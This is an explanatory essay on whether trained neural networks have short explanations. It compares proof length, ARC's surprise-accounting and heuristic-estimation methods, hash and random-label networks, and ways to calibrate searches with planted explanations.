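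For the four frequencies in the main network, the proven limits on relative error were between 0.48 and 0.70, while the actual errors were between 0.03 and 0.05. Yip and colleagues call a limit below 1 non-vacuous, but they calculate that a naive argument gives 0.85, so reading the layer as an integral improves on the naive limit, though not by a huge factor. They trained 151 networks and examined the 100 in which every neuron's input and output frequencies matched. In the cases where the integral was a good approximation, the median limit was 0.40.

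The limits are more than ten times the actual errors because some rectangles are too high and others too low, and these differences partly cancel. Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate the cancellation with little computation. So even here, where they know what the layer computes, the proof is loose for much the same reason as in the four-number network. The result also covers only one layer's error, so it doesn't prove that the whole network is accurate.

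### Proofs from dictionaries

Researchers did a lot of work to produce all these proofs for one small type of network. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to produce such proofs automatically. It also summarizes work by Wu and colleagues on networks that learn mathematical group operations, where a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length.

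A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on many layers at once, so that one set of active dictionary entries describes what all those layers do with an input. To build a proof, first calculate how well the network would perform if the crosscoder's description were exact. Then limit the difference between the description and the real network, layer by layer:

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error,

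where K limits how much the layer can magnify a small change. If K is 2 in each of ten layers, an error at the start can grow about a thousandfold.

The new error arises partly because dictionary entries interact. If each neuron responded to only one active entry, the program could check the entries separately and add up the results. Gross estimated that the number of network runs needed to check pairs of entries is about the square of the number of entries. With the 1,536 entries used in the paper's main experiments, that is about 2.4 million runs, so the method saves work only on datasets larger than that.

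In a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest entry at a neuron accounted for only 30% of the total input from all entries, on average. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on interactions raised this to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. The resulting limits are non-vacuous within a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model, so as of June 2026 the method had not produced a useful proof of that model's performance. It did show which neurons mix several entries and need a better explanation.

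### Weights or trace

Whether the incompressibility claim holds depends on what the proof should be shorter than. Gross told Filan that compact proofs compress the trace, the complete record of the network's computation on every data point, and that this is different from finding a short description of the network.

Replacing a layer with a large dictionary, which is much wider but sparser, makes the network's description longer but can shorten the trace, because each input uses only a few of the parts. The decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues, for example, is little or no shorter than the weights, but it might shorten the trace by a factor of thirty or more because few of its components matter at any one position. A proof would have to show that the other components can be ignored, and the adversarial search found ways of removing them for which this fails.

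In an online discussion, one interpretability researcher argued that it is too early to worry about the length of explanations. The researcher gave the example of someone from the 17th century who sees a car and wants to know how an engine works, and who wouldn't be helped by a list of every plate and cable. The researcher wanted a similar insight into language models, ideally a sketch of a talking program that a person could write without training a network. The reply was that the right comparison is a frame-by-frame record of the moving car, not a list of parts. It argued that this record would eventually convince that person, given the facts that sparks ignite fuel and that burning fuel expands, and that understanding consists of compressing the record.

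The reply explains why the trace is a sensible baseline but doesn't fully answer the objection. The cubic proof compresses the trace enormously without using the most interesting fact about the network, that larger numbers get more attention. Another participant doubted that language models have a few key mechanisms to find, which is close to the incompressibility claim. A third asked how much performance the program could lose, on what range of tasks, and how many lines it could have. The sketch has no fidelity tolerance or length until someone answers those questions.

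Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of up to 20 numbers, and these networks show how far apart the two baselines can be. The weight count for 20 numbers assumes that only the number of positions changes.

| | 4 numbers | 20 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8,320 | 8,832 |
| Cubic proof, operations | 2²⁵ | 2²⁹ |
| Brute-force proof, operations | 2⁴⁷ | 2¹⁴⁸ |
| Bound from the cubic proof | 0.953 | 0.884 |

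If the baseline is the weights, the claim is almost trivially true. Checking a proof of high accuracy requires reading almost every weight, because an unread weight could be large enough to make the network's answers wrong. For example, if the weights that represent one number are skipped, the proof can't cover the 6% of inputs that contain that number. Even the shortest useful proofs for the four-number network take about 250 times as many operations as there are weights.

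With the trace as the baseline, the claim is false for the four-number network if a loss of 4.6 percentage points is acceptable. By the published estimates, the cubic proof is 2²², or about 4 million, times shorter than brute force. Most of that factor doesn't come from understanding what the network learned. Counting the brute-force operations directly gives 25,000 per input, which reduces the factor to about 2¹⁴, or 16,000. If the brute-force program also used the five tables, it would take about 600 operations per input, and the cubic proof would be only about 300 times shorter.

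These details hardly matter for 20 numbers. There are 2¹²⁰ inputs, so the cubic proof is at least 2⁹¹ times shorter than any program that goes through them one by one. But the network has only 6% more weights than before and does much the same thing, so the reduction in length depends heavily on the set of inputs, which a test has to fix in advance.

However, the claim isn't trivially false when the comparison is with the trace. Suppose a network computes a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input thoroughly. The network could have few weights, and therefore a short program, but a vast number of possible inputs. As far as anyone knows, the only way to prove that its first output bit is 1 on at least 49% of inputs would be to run it on about half of them, so no short proof is known.

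## Length as leftover surprise, in bits

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* concludes that provable guarantees won't work for large networks, because proofs must assume the worst case for structureless noise. Proving that something has no structure is also hard in general. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is the obvious guess for anyone who knows of no pattern in them.

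ARC wants explanations that permit this kind of guess. A heuristic explanation is an estimate made by treating everything as unstructured except for the structure that someone has pointed out. It is defeasible, meaning that newly found structure can overturn it. Interpretability researchers already reason this way. If a neuron in an image model detects curves and feeds strongly into a later neuron, they conclude that the later one detects curves too. To prove this, they would have to rule out an "anti-curve" neuron elsewhere that cancels the signal, but in a heuristic explanation they can assume there is none until someone finds one.

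### Adding up surprise

ARC measures heuristic explanations in bits of surprise. An event with probability p carries log₂ 1/p bits, so something that had one chance in 1,024 of happening carries 10 bits. The formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation counts the facts it relies on that could easily have been different. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behavior still seems to someone who knows those facts. These terms correspond to the length of a proof and the tightness of its bound, but both are in bits, so we can add them without having to decide how much accuracy a shorter proof is worth.

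ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The top half combines the inputs in pairs, then the results in pairs, until one value is left. The bottom half does this with the same inputs, and a final gate combines the two values. The gates look random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for every input.

| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
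|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Eight binary inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible settings. Without an explanation, each output is equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so each carries 1 bit.

The final gate could have been AND or OR, so specifying that it is OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE unless both inputs are FALSE, so it outputs TRUE with probability ¾ on random inputs. Each of the 256 outputs then carries log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, bits of surprise.

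The two halves of the circuit have 15 pairs of corresponding places where a NOT gate could be. In each of the eight pairs next to the circuit's inputs, exactly one place has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, either both places have one or neither does. Specifying this pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits.

Corresponding values in the two halves therefore start out as exact opposites, with a correlation of −1. If the next pair of corresponding gates are of different kinds, their outputs are still exact opposites, but if they are of the same kind, the correlation disappears on average. So someone who hasn't noticed which gates are which should expect each layer to halve the correlation, leaving −0.125 after three layers. The chance that both inputs to the final gate are FALSE falls from 0.25 to 0.21875, so each TRUE now carries about 0.356 bits.

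The remaining pattern is that every AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other. There are seven pairs, so noticing this takes 7 bits. The bottom half then always computes the opposite of the top half, because "not (a and b)" means the same as "(not a) or (not b)". So one of the final gate's inputs is always TRUE, and no surprise is left. Unlike the earlier explanations, this one is also a proof.

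The pattern of NOT gates reduces the total by less than a tenth of a bit, although the full explanation depends on it. Noticing the pattern of AND and OR gates before the pattern of NOT gates would raise the total to 114.25 bits. An automated search that accepts only improvements could easily miss the best explanation.

The sum resembles a two-part code but measures something else. A two-part code for the 256 outputs would choose the rule "always TRUE", which is very short but doesn't explain why this circuit follows it. A description of the circuit takes only 45 bits, one for each of its 15 gates and one for each of the 30 places where a NOT gate could be, but it isn't enough either, because the outputs are just as surprising to someone who has read it. A training recipe also doesn't count as an explanation here, because it leaves the network's accuracy just as surprising.

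### When to stop looking

ARC compares the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. Choosing one option out of 2ᵏ takes k bits of optimization. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, copied it in negated form to make the bottom half, and joined the two with an OR gate. This fixed 23 choices that would otherwise have been random, which equals the total surprise of the best explanation, so there is no reason to expect a better one. If the best known explanation had a total surprise of 107 bits, 84 bits of coincidence would still be unexplained, and it would be worth looking for a better explanation.

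Under this standard, a lookup table can be a good enough explanation. If a network has memorized a million unrelated telephone numbers, training had to put about 33 million bits into it, and a table of the numbers has about the same total surprise. ARC accepts the table if no other explanation has a lower total. If the network has learned a rule that generalizes, an explanation that uses the rule may well have a lower total than the table.

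The incompressibility claim then becomes a comparison between the lowest total surprise any explanation can achieve and the number of bits of optimization. If the two are about equal, the network has a full explanation, even if both are nearly as large as the weights. If the surprise is much larger, the network does something that nobody could account for by its structure or its training. A network full of memorized facts can therefore have a full explanation in ARC's sense, even though it has no short explanation in the original sense.

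ARC bets that the surprise is never much larger. An overview by one of ARC's researchers calls the underlying idea the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if a computation does something a simple heuristic estimate would not predict, there is a structural reason for it. In *Returning to ARC*, the group's executive director divides the research plan into two bets: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that finding them is tractable for neural networks. The director considers the first very likely but puts the chance of the second below one half.

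### Measuring the amount of optimization

For the four-number network, we can calculate how much surprise there is without an explanation. If each answer had a one in 64 chance of being right, an accuracy of 99.92% on 16.8 million inputs would carry about 100 million bits of surprise. The weights are 266,240 bits long, which is an upper limit on the amount of optimization. A full explanation therefore has to eliminate more than 99.7% of the surprise.

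It isn't clear that the reasoning behind the cubic proof does this. The proof checks about 180,000 simplified cases. If every correct answer among them counts as a one-in-64 coincidence, the checks alone carry up to a million bits, about four times the limit. This count is pessimistic because a result predictable from earlier checks adds little or nothing.

The true amount of optimization is probably well below the length of the weights. As with the compressed weights earlier, we could measure it as log₂ 1/v, where v is now the fraction of random weight settings that perform at least as well as the trained network. For a large network, v is far too small to measure by drawing weights at random. Researchers can estimate the size of the region of good settings around the trained weights, but there may be other such regions, so this gives only another upper limit on the amount of optimization.

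Any explanation we find likewise gives only an upper limit on the lowest possible surprise. With upper limits on both numbers, we can show that a particular explanation is inadequate if its total exceeds the length of the weights. We need a lower limit on the optimization to show that a network has a full explanation, and a lower limit on the surprise of every possible explanation to show that it has none.

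The comparison works best for networks far smaller than the four-number one. The smallest model that ARC analyzes in detail has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers and gives the position of the smaller one, with an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. The possible inputs fall into six regions, and within each the model compares a multiple of one number with a multiple of the other. ARC's explanation has three sources of surprise:

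- the signs of the 10 parameters, and whether each of 4 parameters is above or below 1 in size (14 bits)
- which multiplier is larger in each of 4 regions (4 bits)
- the near equality of the two multipliers in the other 2 regions, to within 1 part in 2¹¹ (22 bits)

The total is about 40 bits, compared with 320 for the weights at 32 bits each. ARC says this plausibly matches the amount of optimization, because training probably had to make those multipliers nearly equal. That judgment is reasonable, and it looks feasible to test by measurement. If ARC is right, roughly one in a trillion random weight settings should do as well as the trained weights, and a computer could test several trillion because most would fail on the first few inputs.

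Checking every region soon takes too much computation, because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For the 32-parameter model, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks, and is less sure that the result is a full explanation. In the 432-parameter model, which finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do. One holds the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. ARC used the idea to build a larger network by hand that reaches 99%. But the other 11 neurons in the trained model are more densely connected, and ARC couldn't turn its partial understanding into an adequate estimate of the model's accuracy.

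### Estimates for the running example

Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) gives a heuristic explanation for a transformer of the same design as the four-number network, but trained on ten different numbers at a time. The estimator works from the weights, without running the network on any inputs. It tracks the distribution of each internal value from the attention scores to the output, storing each distribution as the averages of ten equally likely ranges. Wu usually assumes that two values are independent, where a proof would assume their worst combination.

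The score is the average probability that the network gives to the right answer. Wu's estimate was 0.99992, and the measured value was 0.99990. The cubic proof by Gross and colleagues gives a bound about 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy of the four-number networks. The networks and scores differ, so the comparison is rough, but the estimate is much closer than the proved bound.

A nearly perfect network is an easy case, though, because guessing exactly 1 would also have been off by only 0.0001. Wu's harder test used 100 copies of the network with random noise added to the weights. On these, the estimates were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high, so they cannot all be valid lower bounds. Wu had not calculated the total surprise but strongly suspected it would exceed the budget set by the number of parameters.

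### Competing with random sampling

Since 2025, ARC has mostly judged its estimates by whether they are as accurate as random sampling, which is a more practical standard. ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes the matching sampling principle, that every network has an explanation that lets a mechanistic estimator, one that works from the network's structure, do at least as well as sampling in the same computing time. Suppose the known structure suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the output is 1 on all 100 inputs checked. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator counts those 100 inputs but still assumes an average of 0 for the rest, because it has no structural reason to change that estimate.

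The principle allows an explanation to be about as long as the network's parameters, and ARC expects that humans may be unable to understand such an explanation. The principle and the incompressibility claim could therefore both be true. An explanation could have satisfied an earlier version of the principle by simply stating the average output, so ARC's final version requires good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the same network.

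ARC first met this standard on mathematical problems, such as estimating how often random inputs satisfy a random logical formula. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) then met it for multilayer perceptrons with random weights. Their method tracks cumulants, numbers that summarize a distribution. The lowest orders are the averages and the correlations between pairs of neurons, and the higher orders describe how the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, up to a chosen order K. For a network with n neurons per layer, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

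At a fixed depth and for small enough errors, the best version is provably faster than sampling by a factor of about n. The proof covers only neurons that apply polynomial functions, but the method also did well in experiments with ReLU networks. With 256 neurons per layer, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. At eight layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling.

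The method has a bigger advantage with rare events. Using only as much compute as 5,695 random samples would take, Wu and colleagues estimated probabilities of about two in a million to within 30%. That many random samples would usually not include even one such event.

These results show that the default assumption of no structure works well when it is true. A network with random weights has no learned structure for an explanation to point out. In a trained network, some of the higher-order terms that the method drops may matter a great deal, and the estimator would need an explanation that identifies them. ARC suggests describing the trained weights as a typical random draw from some more structured distribution, which would amount to compressing them. According to the researcher's overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it in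 an estimate. *Returning to ARC* gives the group's most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of success before AI makes its work obsolete.

### How surprising is surprising?

The number of bits depends on which alternatives are considered. Noticing the OR gate takes 1 bit because ARC considered only AND and OR. If the gate could have been any of the 16 kinds with two inputs, it would take 4 bits. In an online discussion of the example, a defender of the method conceded that the choice of alternatives is somewhat arbitrary and that the problem was unresolved.

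The starting assumption about the outputs matters even more. ARC treats them as 256 independent coin tosses. If we instead assumed that one circuit in ten gives the same output for every input, with TRUE and FALSE equally common, an always-TRUE circuit would have a probability of at least 1 in 20. It would carry at most 4.3 bits of surprise without any explanation, so the 23-bit explanation would be worse than none. Anyone testing the incompressibility claim would have to fix these assumptions before looking at the network, just as a test based on program length has to fix the language.

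A defeasible explanation also offers no guarantee. If someone points out the curve detector but not the neuron that cancels it, the estimate will be wrong, and nothing in the explanation will reveal the mistake. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search for structure will make its conclusions robust, but a search can fail. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. ARC accepts in its overview that analyzing the finished weights of a network scrambled in this way would be hopeless.

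ARC proposes building the explanation during training, recording each new piece of structure as it appears in the weights. ARC conjectures that this would take about as much computation as training. A model's developer could do this, but an outside auditor with only the finished weights could not.

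## How the measures disagree, and how to design a test

A scrambled network may have a short description even if an auditor can't unscramble it, because the original program, the scrambler and its random key together reproduce the network exactly. Whether the network counts as compressible depends on the measure. Some simpler constructed networks show the same disagreement and are easier to analyze.

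| Network | Shortest program | Weights after generic compression | Logic gates | Proof about its outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudorandom weights from a seed | short | hardly any shorter | many, as far as anyone knows | no short one known |
| Hand-built hash function | short | much shorter | few for its size | no short one known |
| Random labels, memorized to capacity | long | long | about as many as a lookup table | long |

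### Pseudorandom weights

Suppose a network has 10 million 4-bit weights, all generated from a 128-bit seed. Finzi and colleagues describe how JAX, a library for training networks, generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. A program containing the generator and the seed might be a kilobyte long, and it would print all 40 million bits in moments.

To anyone without the seed, the bits are as good as coin tosses, so an efficient compressor saves almost nothing.

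Nobody knows a short proof about the outputs of a large network with pseudorandom weights, since a proof has to treat the weights as structureless noise. The result is different for leftover surprise. ARC's method estimates the average output of wide, shallow networks with random weights using less computation than sampling, and it should work equally well with pseudorandom weights. If it did noticeably worse, it could efficiently distinguish pseudorandom weights from random ones, which a secure generator rules out.

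A network's weights can also need a long description when its function needs only a short one. Suppose someone adds a million random weights to the four-number network and multiplies their combined output by zero. Almost certainly no short program prints the new weights, but the network's answers haven't changed. ARC raises a subtler version of this as an objection to its own idea of explaining a network by compressing its weights. If a network begins by applying a one-way function (easy to compute, hard to invert) to its weights, the later layers use only the result, so only the result needs a short description.

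### A network that computes a hash

Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes a puzzle in which the trading firm published a hand-built network with its weights and asked people to work out what it does. The network computes MD5, a function that scrambles text into 128 bits, and outputs 1 if the result equals a stored value and 0 otherwise. MD5 has 64 steps, each with a few 32-bit additions and bitwise operations, so by a rough count 50,000 gates are enough to compute the rule. Python's standard library includes MD5, so the whole rule, including the stored value, fits in 100 characters of Python.

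The network has a short exact explanation, but there seems to be no shorter one that usefully approximates the 128 bits. As far as anyone knows, each bit looks random to anyone who hasn't computed the whole function. On a length-error curve, the error of the best known explanations stays at chance level until the full program fits, then drops straight to zero.

The curve for the final output is very different. The one-digit explanation "always 0" is right for all but about one random input in 2¹²⁸, so its average error is almost zero. It still fails a worst-case test, because it is wrong on exactly the inputs a solver is meant to find.

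A student named Alex tried to simplify the network automatically. Merging nodes that only copied or duplicated others cut it from about 2 million nodes to 75,000. A constraint solver then reduced 200,000 yes-or-no variables to 20,000 and got no further, which left what Jane Street calls an "irreducibly complex" core. Alex next noticed that the pattern of layer widths repeated 32 times, guessed that the network computed a hash, and tried the common hash functions until MD5 matched, which gave a one-line explanation of the core.

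Because of a bug, the network computes the wrong MD5 hash for inputs longer than 32 characters. This almost never changes the final 0, so the one-line rule still describes the output very well. But the rule misdescribes the internal computation on all those longer inputs, and an exact account of that computation must also describe the bug.

### Random labels

Suppose a network is trained to give random answers, each a number from 0 to 63, to a fixed list of 5,000 inputs, and learns them all. The answers contain 30,000 bits. Any program that reproduces them almost certainly needs about that many bits, and so does any compressed file of the weights. A circuit of 1,200 gates can be written down in about 30,000 bits, so a circuit that gives these answers almost certainly needs at least roughly 1,200 gates. A proof that the network gives these answers has to cover all 5,000.

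The answers must come from a physical source of randomness, such as electrical noise, because a seeded generator and its seed would again be a short program that produces them. The network must also have memorized nearly as much as its weights can store. If a network with a billion weights has memorized only 5,000 answers, the list of answers explains its behavior on those inputs and is far shorter than the weights.

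### What could settle a lower bound

On every measure, someone can refute an incompressibility claim by producing a short explanation and checking it. Proving the claim is much harder.

If length means the length of the shortest program, Chaitin's theorem rules out proving that any particular list's length exceeds some constant. But we know the labels were generated at random, so the counting argument shows that a short program is very unlikely to print them, as it does for the million coin tosses. The chance that any program within the four-number test's limit of 26,600 bits prints the 30,000-bit list of labels is below 2^−3,399.

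Circuit size has no such barrier, because only finitely many circuits have fewer than a given number of gates, and a computer could in principle try each one on every input. The circuit described earlier uses 102 gates to find the largest of four numbers. To show by exhaustion that 101 gates are too few, the computer would have to check at least about 2^1,000 circuits. Proof length in a fixed proof system can also be found by exhaustive search in principle, but there are about 2^1,000 candidate proofs of 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters.

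Mathematicians can sometimes bound the length of the shortest computation without an exhaustive search. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI settled how many operations the Fourier transform takes when each gate forms a weighted sum of two values. For N samples, the number grows as N√(log N), up to arbitrarily small extra powers of the logarithm. A network layer that stores the transform of 1,024 samples as a plain matrix has about a million weights, while the classic fast algorithm takes on the order of 10,000 operations. The new lower bound limits how far anyone can shorten the computation, but it grows even more slowly than the fast algorithm's operation count and is far below the number of weights in the layer.

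Without a proof, people rely on the fact that nobody has found anything shorter. Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, recalls that most experts believed n log n steps to be the best possible for multiplying n-bit integers. Then an AI found a slightly faster method. Experts made the opposite mistake about matrix multiplication. Aaronson often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the exponent was 2, which would have meant that much faster methods remained to be found, but it turned out to be 9/4.

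### Why a search needs planted explanations

A failed search is informative only if the same search would probably have succeeded had there been something to find. Researchers can measure this by planting short explanations in some networks and counting how many the search recovers. Suppose it recovers a share d of them, and suppose we start out thinking it equally likely that a given network has a short explanation or has none. If the search then fails on that network, the probability that it has one anyway is

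(1 − d) / (2 − d).

This is 9% for a search that recovers 90% of the planted explanations and 47% for one that recovers 10%, so in the second case we learn almost nothing from the failure. Alex's constraint solver was the second kind of search, at least for hash functions.

The formula assumes that planted explanations are as hard to find as natural ones. This assumption is the weakest point of any such test, and how well it holds depends largely on how the explanations are planted.

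### Networks compiled from known programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns programs written in RASP into the weights of a transformer. RASP is a small language whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts. One operation selects positions in the input and averages the values there, as an attention head does. Another transforms the value at each position separately, as a layer of neurons does. A four-line RASP program sorts a list of distinct numbers by counting how many are smaller than each one and moving it to the matching position.

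The compiler gives every variable its own dimensions, so compiled networks are sparse and much tidier than trained ones. A search could find short explanations of compiled networks and still miss equally short ones in trained networks. Lindner and colleagues therefore regard tests on compiled networks as a "minimum bar".

They tried to make the networks more realistic by compressing them into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained one matrix that translates between the original dimensions and a smaller set. They trained it to make the compressed network match the original's final output and the output of every layer. A program that computes what fraction of the letters so far are x went from 14 dimensions to 6 with no real loss. In a version with 8 dimensions, the variables the program needs mostly kept their own dimensions, the irrelevant letters disappeared, and the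 position markers shared dimensions.

Compression was less successful for sorting. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The compiled network marks a number's destination by switching on one of several dimensions, while the compressed one seems to store it as a single quantity. The planted program therefore still explains the compressed network's answers but no longer exactly describes its internal computation. This makes the compressed network a usable control only for tests that target the answers, not the mechanism.

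Sharkey and colleagues mention another way to plant an explanation, interchange intervention training, which trains a conventional network so that swapping internal values between two inputs changes its output as the same swap would change the program's. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) used a strict form of this method to extend InterpBench, a benchmark of networks with planted circuits. Of 30 candidates, 21 failed to reproduce their program's behavior on new inputs and one program took too long to compile, which left 8. Without the test on new inputs, researchers would have blamed a search method for failing to find explanations that weren't there.

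Hand-built networks are a third option. In ARC's AlgZoo, the trained network that finds the second-largest of three numbers is right 98.5% of the time, compared with 99.99% for a hand-built one. Running the same search for explanations on both networks would help show whether the task or the training makes an explanation hard to find.

### Benchmarks that run part of the test

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues came closest to running the whole test. They trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks and artificial languages, and translated each network into a program in a variant of RASP. The translation is exact if a linear step can replace layer normalization, which rescales the values inside the network. They then deleted parts of the program as long as its predictions still matched the network's, and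 replaced learned matrices with simple named operations where they could. They varied the penalty on size to draw a length-error curve for each network, measuring length in lines of code.

For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, the translation of a one-layer network had 56 lines and the translation of a four-layer network had 16,201,616, but both translations shrank to three lines.

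Huang and colleagues count a program as a success if it agrees with the network on at least 90% of inputs. Where the network still worked on strings longer than those it was trained on, they succeeded on all 8 algorithmic tasks and 9 of the 14 languages. They failed on the other three tasks and three languages, where no network handled longer strings. They interpret these failures as a finding about the networks, which may use tangled rules of thumb that no short program can express.

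That reading is plausible, but the experiment had no planted explanations to calibrate the search. The nearest substitute is the set of networks that generalized to longer strings, because theory links that ability to short RASP programs. If all 22 of those networks have such a program, the search found 17 of them, or 77%. By the formula above, a failed search would then lower a 50% chance that a network has a short program to about 19%. The chance is probably higher than that for the networks that didn't generalize, because the linear replacement for layer normalization tends to work for those that do, so the search may be worse at finding programs in the others. The search would also miss a short program in a language very different from RASP.

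Counting lines of code can also understate an explanation's length, since one line may contain an arbitrary learned matrix. With 64 symbols, such a matrix has 4,096 entries, which take 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. That is more than twice what the four-number test allows for an entire explanation. The program for copying a string without repeated symbols is in fact short, because it uses only named operations, but the sorting program contains a learned matrix and a learned function.

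Agreement on 90% of sampled inputs doesn't rule out rare failures, and even perfect agreement may not. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studies transformers whose restricted design lets researchers extract what they learned as Python code. Some of these programs scored 100% on sampled tests, but a formal verifier found inputs on which they break the task's rules.

In the first phase of a public contest run by ARC, entrants estimated the average outputs of networks with random weights and 32 layers of 256 neurons, within a fixed computing budget. According to jamesrahenry, one of the entrants, methods that used only formulas lost to carefully designed sampling. One team then replaced every approximation in the standard formula method with the exact value, and this version would still have placed only about fifth. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary failed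 search because it limits what any improvement to those approximations could gain, including improvements nobody has thought of yet.

The contest also shows how a benchmark can mislead. The organizers grade each entry on 100 networks, 50 public and 50 hidden. By chance, the public networks were unusually easy (the probability of this was about one in 500), and some entrants had tuned their methods to them.

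### A test with known answers

A fuller test can extend the one proposed for the four-number network by adding the limit on computing time per answer. Researchers declare a finite set of inputs in advance and count every matrix, selector and exception toward the length of the Python program. They record the shortest program found at several error rates, such as 10%, 1%, 0.1% and zero, and look for the worst failures by using a verifier or checking every input.

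Each point on the resulting curve needs two baselines at the same error rate: a compact lookup table, and the weights after rounding and generic compression. The second baseline guards against programs that only re-encode the weights more compactly, which Queloz and Beckmann would compare to a stenographer's shorthand. Rounding the four-number network's weights to 4 bits each gives 33,280 bits. If the rounded network stays within the allowed error, a program ten times shorter than this baseline can have at most 3,328 bits, or 416 characters, which is one-eighth of what the earlier version of the test allowed.

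For random labels, we know the whole curve before running any search. If there are m equally likely answers, a program that gets a share D of them wrong needs about

log₂ m − H(D) − D log₂(m − 1)

bits per answer, where H(D) = D log₂ 1/D + (1 − D) log₂ 1/(1 − D). This is a standard result in information theory. For 5,000 answers from 0 to 63, it gives these lengths:

| Errors allowed | Bits needed |
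|---|---|
| None | 30,000 |
| 1% | about 29,300 |
| 10% | about 24,700 |
| 50% | about 10,100 |

If a search returns a much shorter program than this, either the search has a bug or some of the labels have leaked into the free background.

Networks between the two extremes may be the most useful controls. Suppose a network learns to output the largest of four numbers, except on 1,000 randomly chosen inputs where it learns a random wrong answer. If it makes no other errors, its shortest exact explanation is about 21,500 bits long, but the rule alone is right on 99.99% of inputs. Researchers can vary the number of exceptions to make a series of networks with known curves and see how close the search gets to each. The people running the search shouldn't know which networks are controls, and some networks should stay hidden until the method is final.

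### Patterns across model sizes

The general incompressibility claim is about large networks, so the test needs networks of several sizes. The task should get harder as the network grows, because otherwise a bigger network may just have more spare weights. The three-line programs for one-layer and four-layer networks show that explanations needn't grow with the architecture, but both networks do the same task, finding the most frequent character.

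At a fixed error rate, let S be the length of the shorter baseline and L the length of the shortest explanation found. Suppose L grows roughly in proportion to Sᵃ. The claim gains support if a is close to 1, L stays close to S, and the search still recovers planted explanations at every size. If a is well below 1, the claim fails for large enough networks. For example, if a = ½ and the explanation is half as long as the baseline when the baseline is 100,000 bits, it will be only 1/200 as long when the baseline is a billion bits. The claim also fails if L stays at, say, a hundredth of S at every size.

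If the search stops recovering planted explanations above some size, its failures on larger networks are not evidence for either side. In AlgZoo, that size may already fall somewhere between the 32-parameter network and the 432-parameter one that ARC couldn't fully explain. To tell whether the network or the method is responsible, we would need to know whether the same methods can recover the rule from a hand-built network of about 432 parameters, without using knowledge of how it was built.

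For language models, researchers should report L both with and without a list of memorized facts, since the facts alone could make L grow in proportion to S. Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument about edge cases suggests that a would depend on the allowed error, even with the facts removed. At an error rate of 10%, a would be well below 1, because a few broad rules cover most inputs. As the allowed error approaches zero, a would rise toward 1, because the explanation would consist mostly of rare cases.
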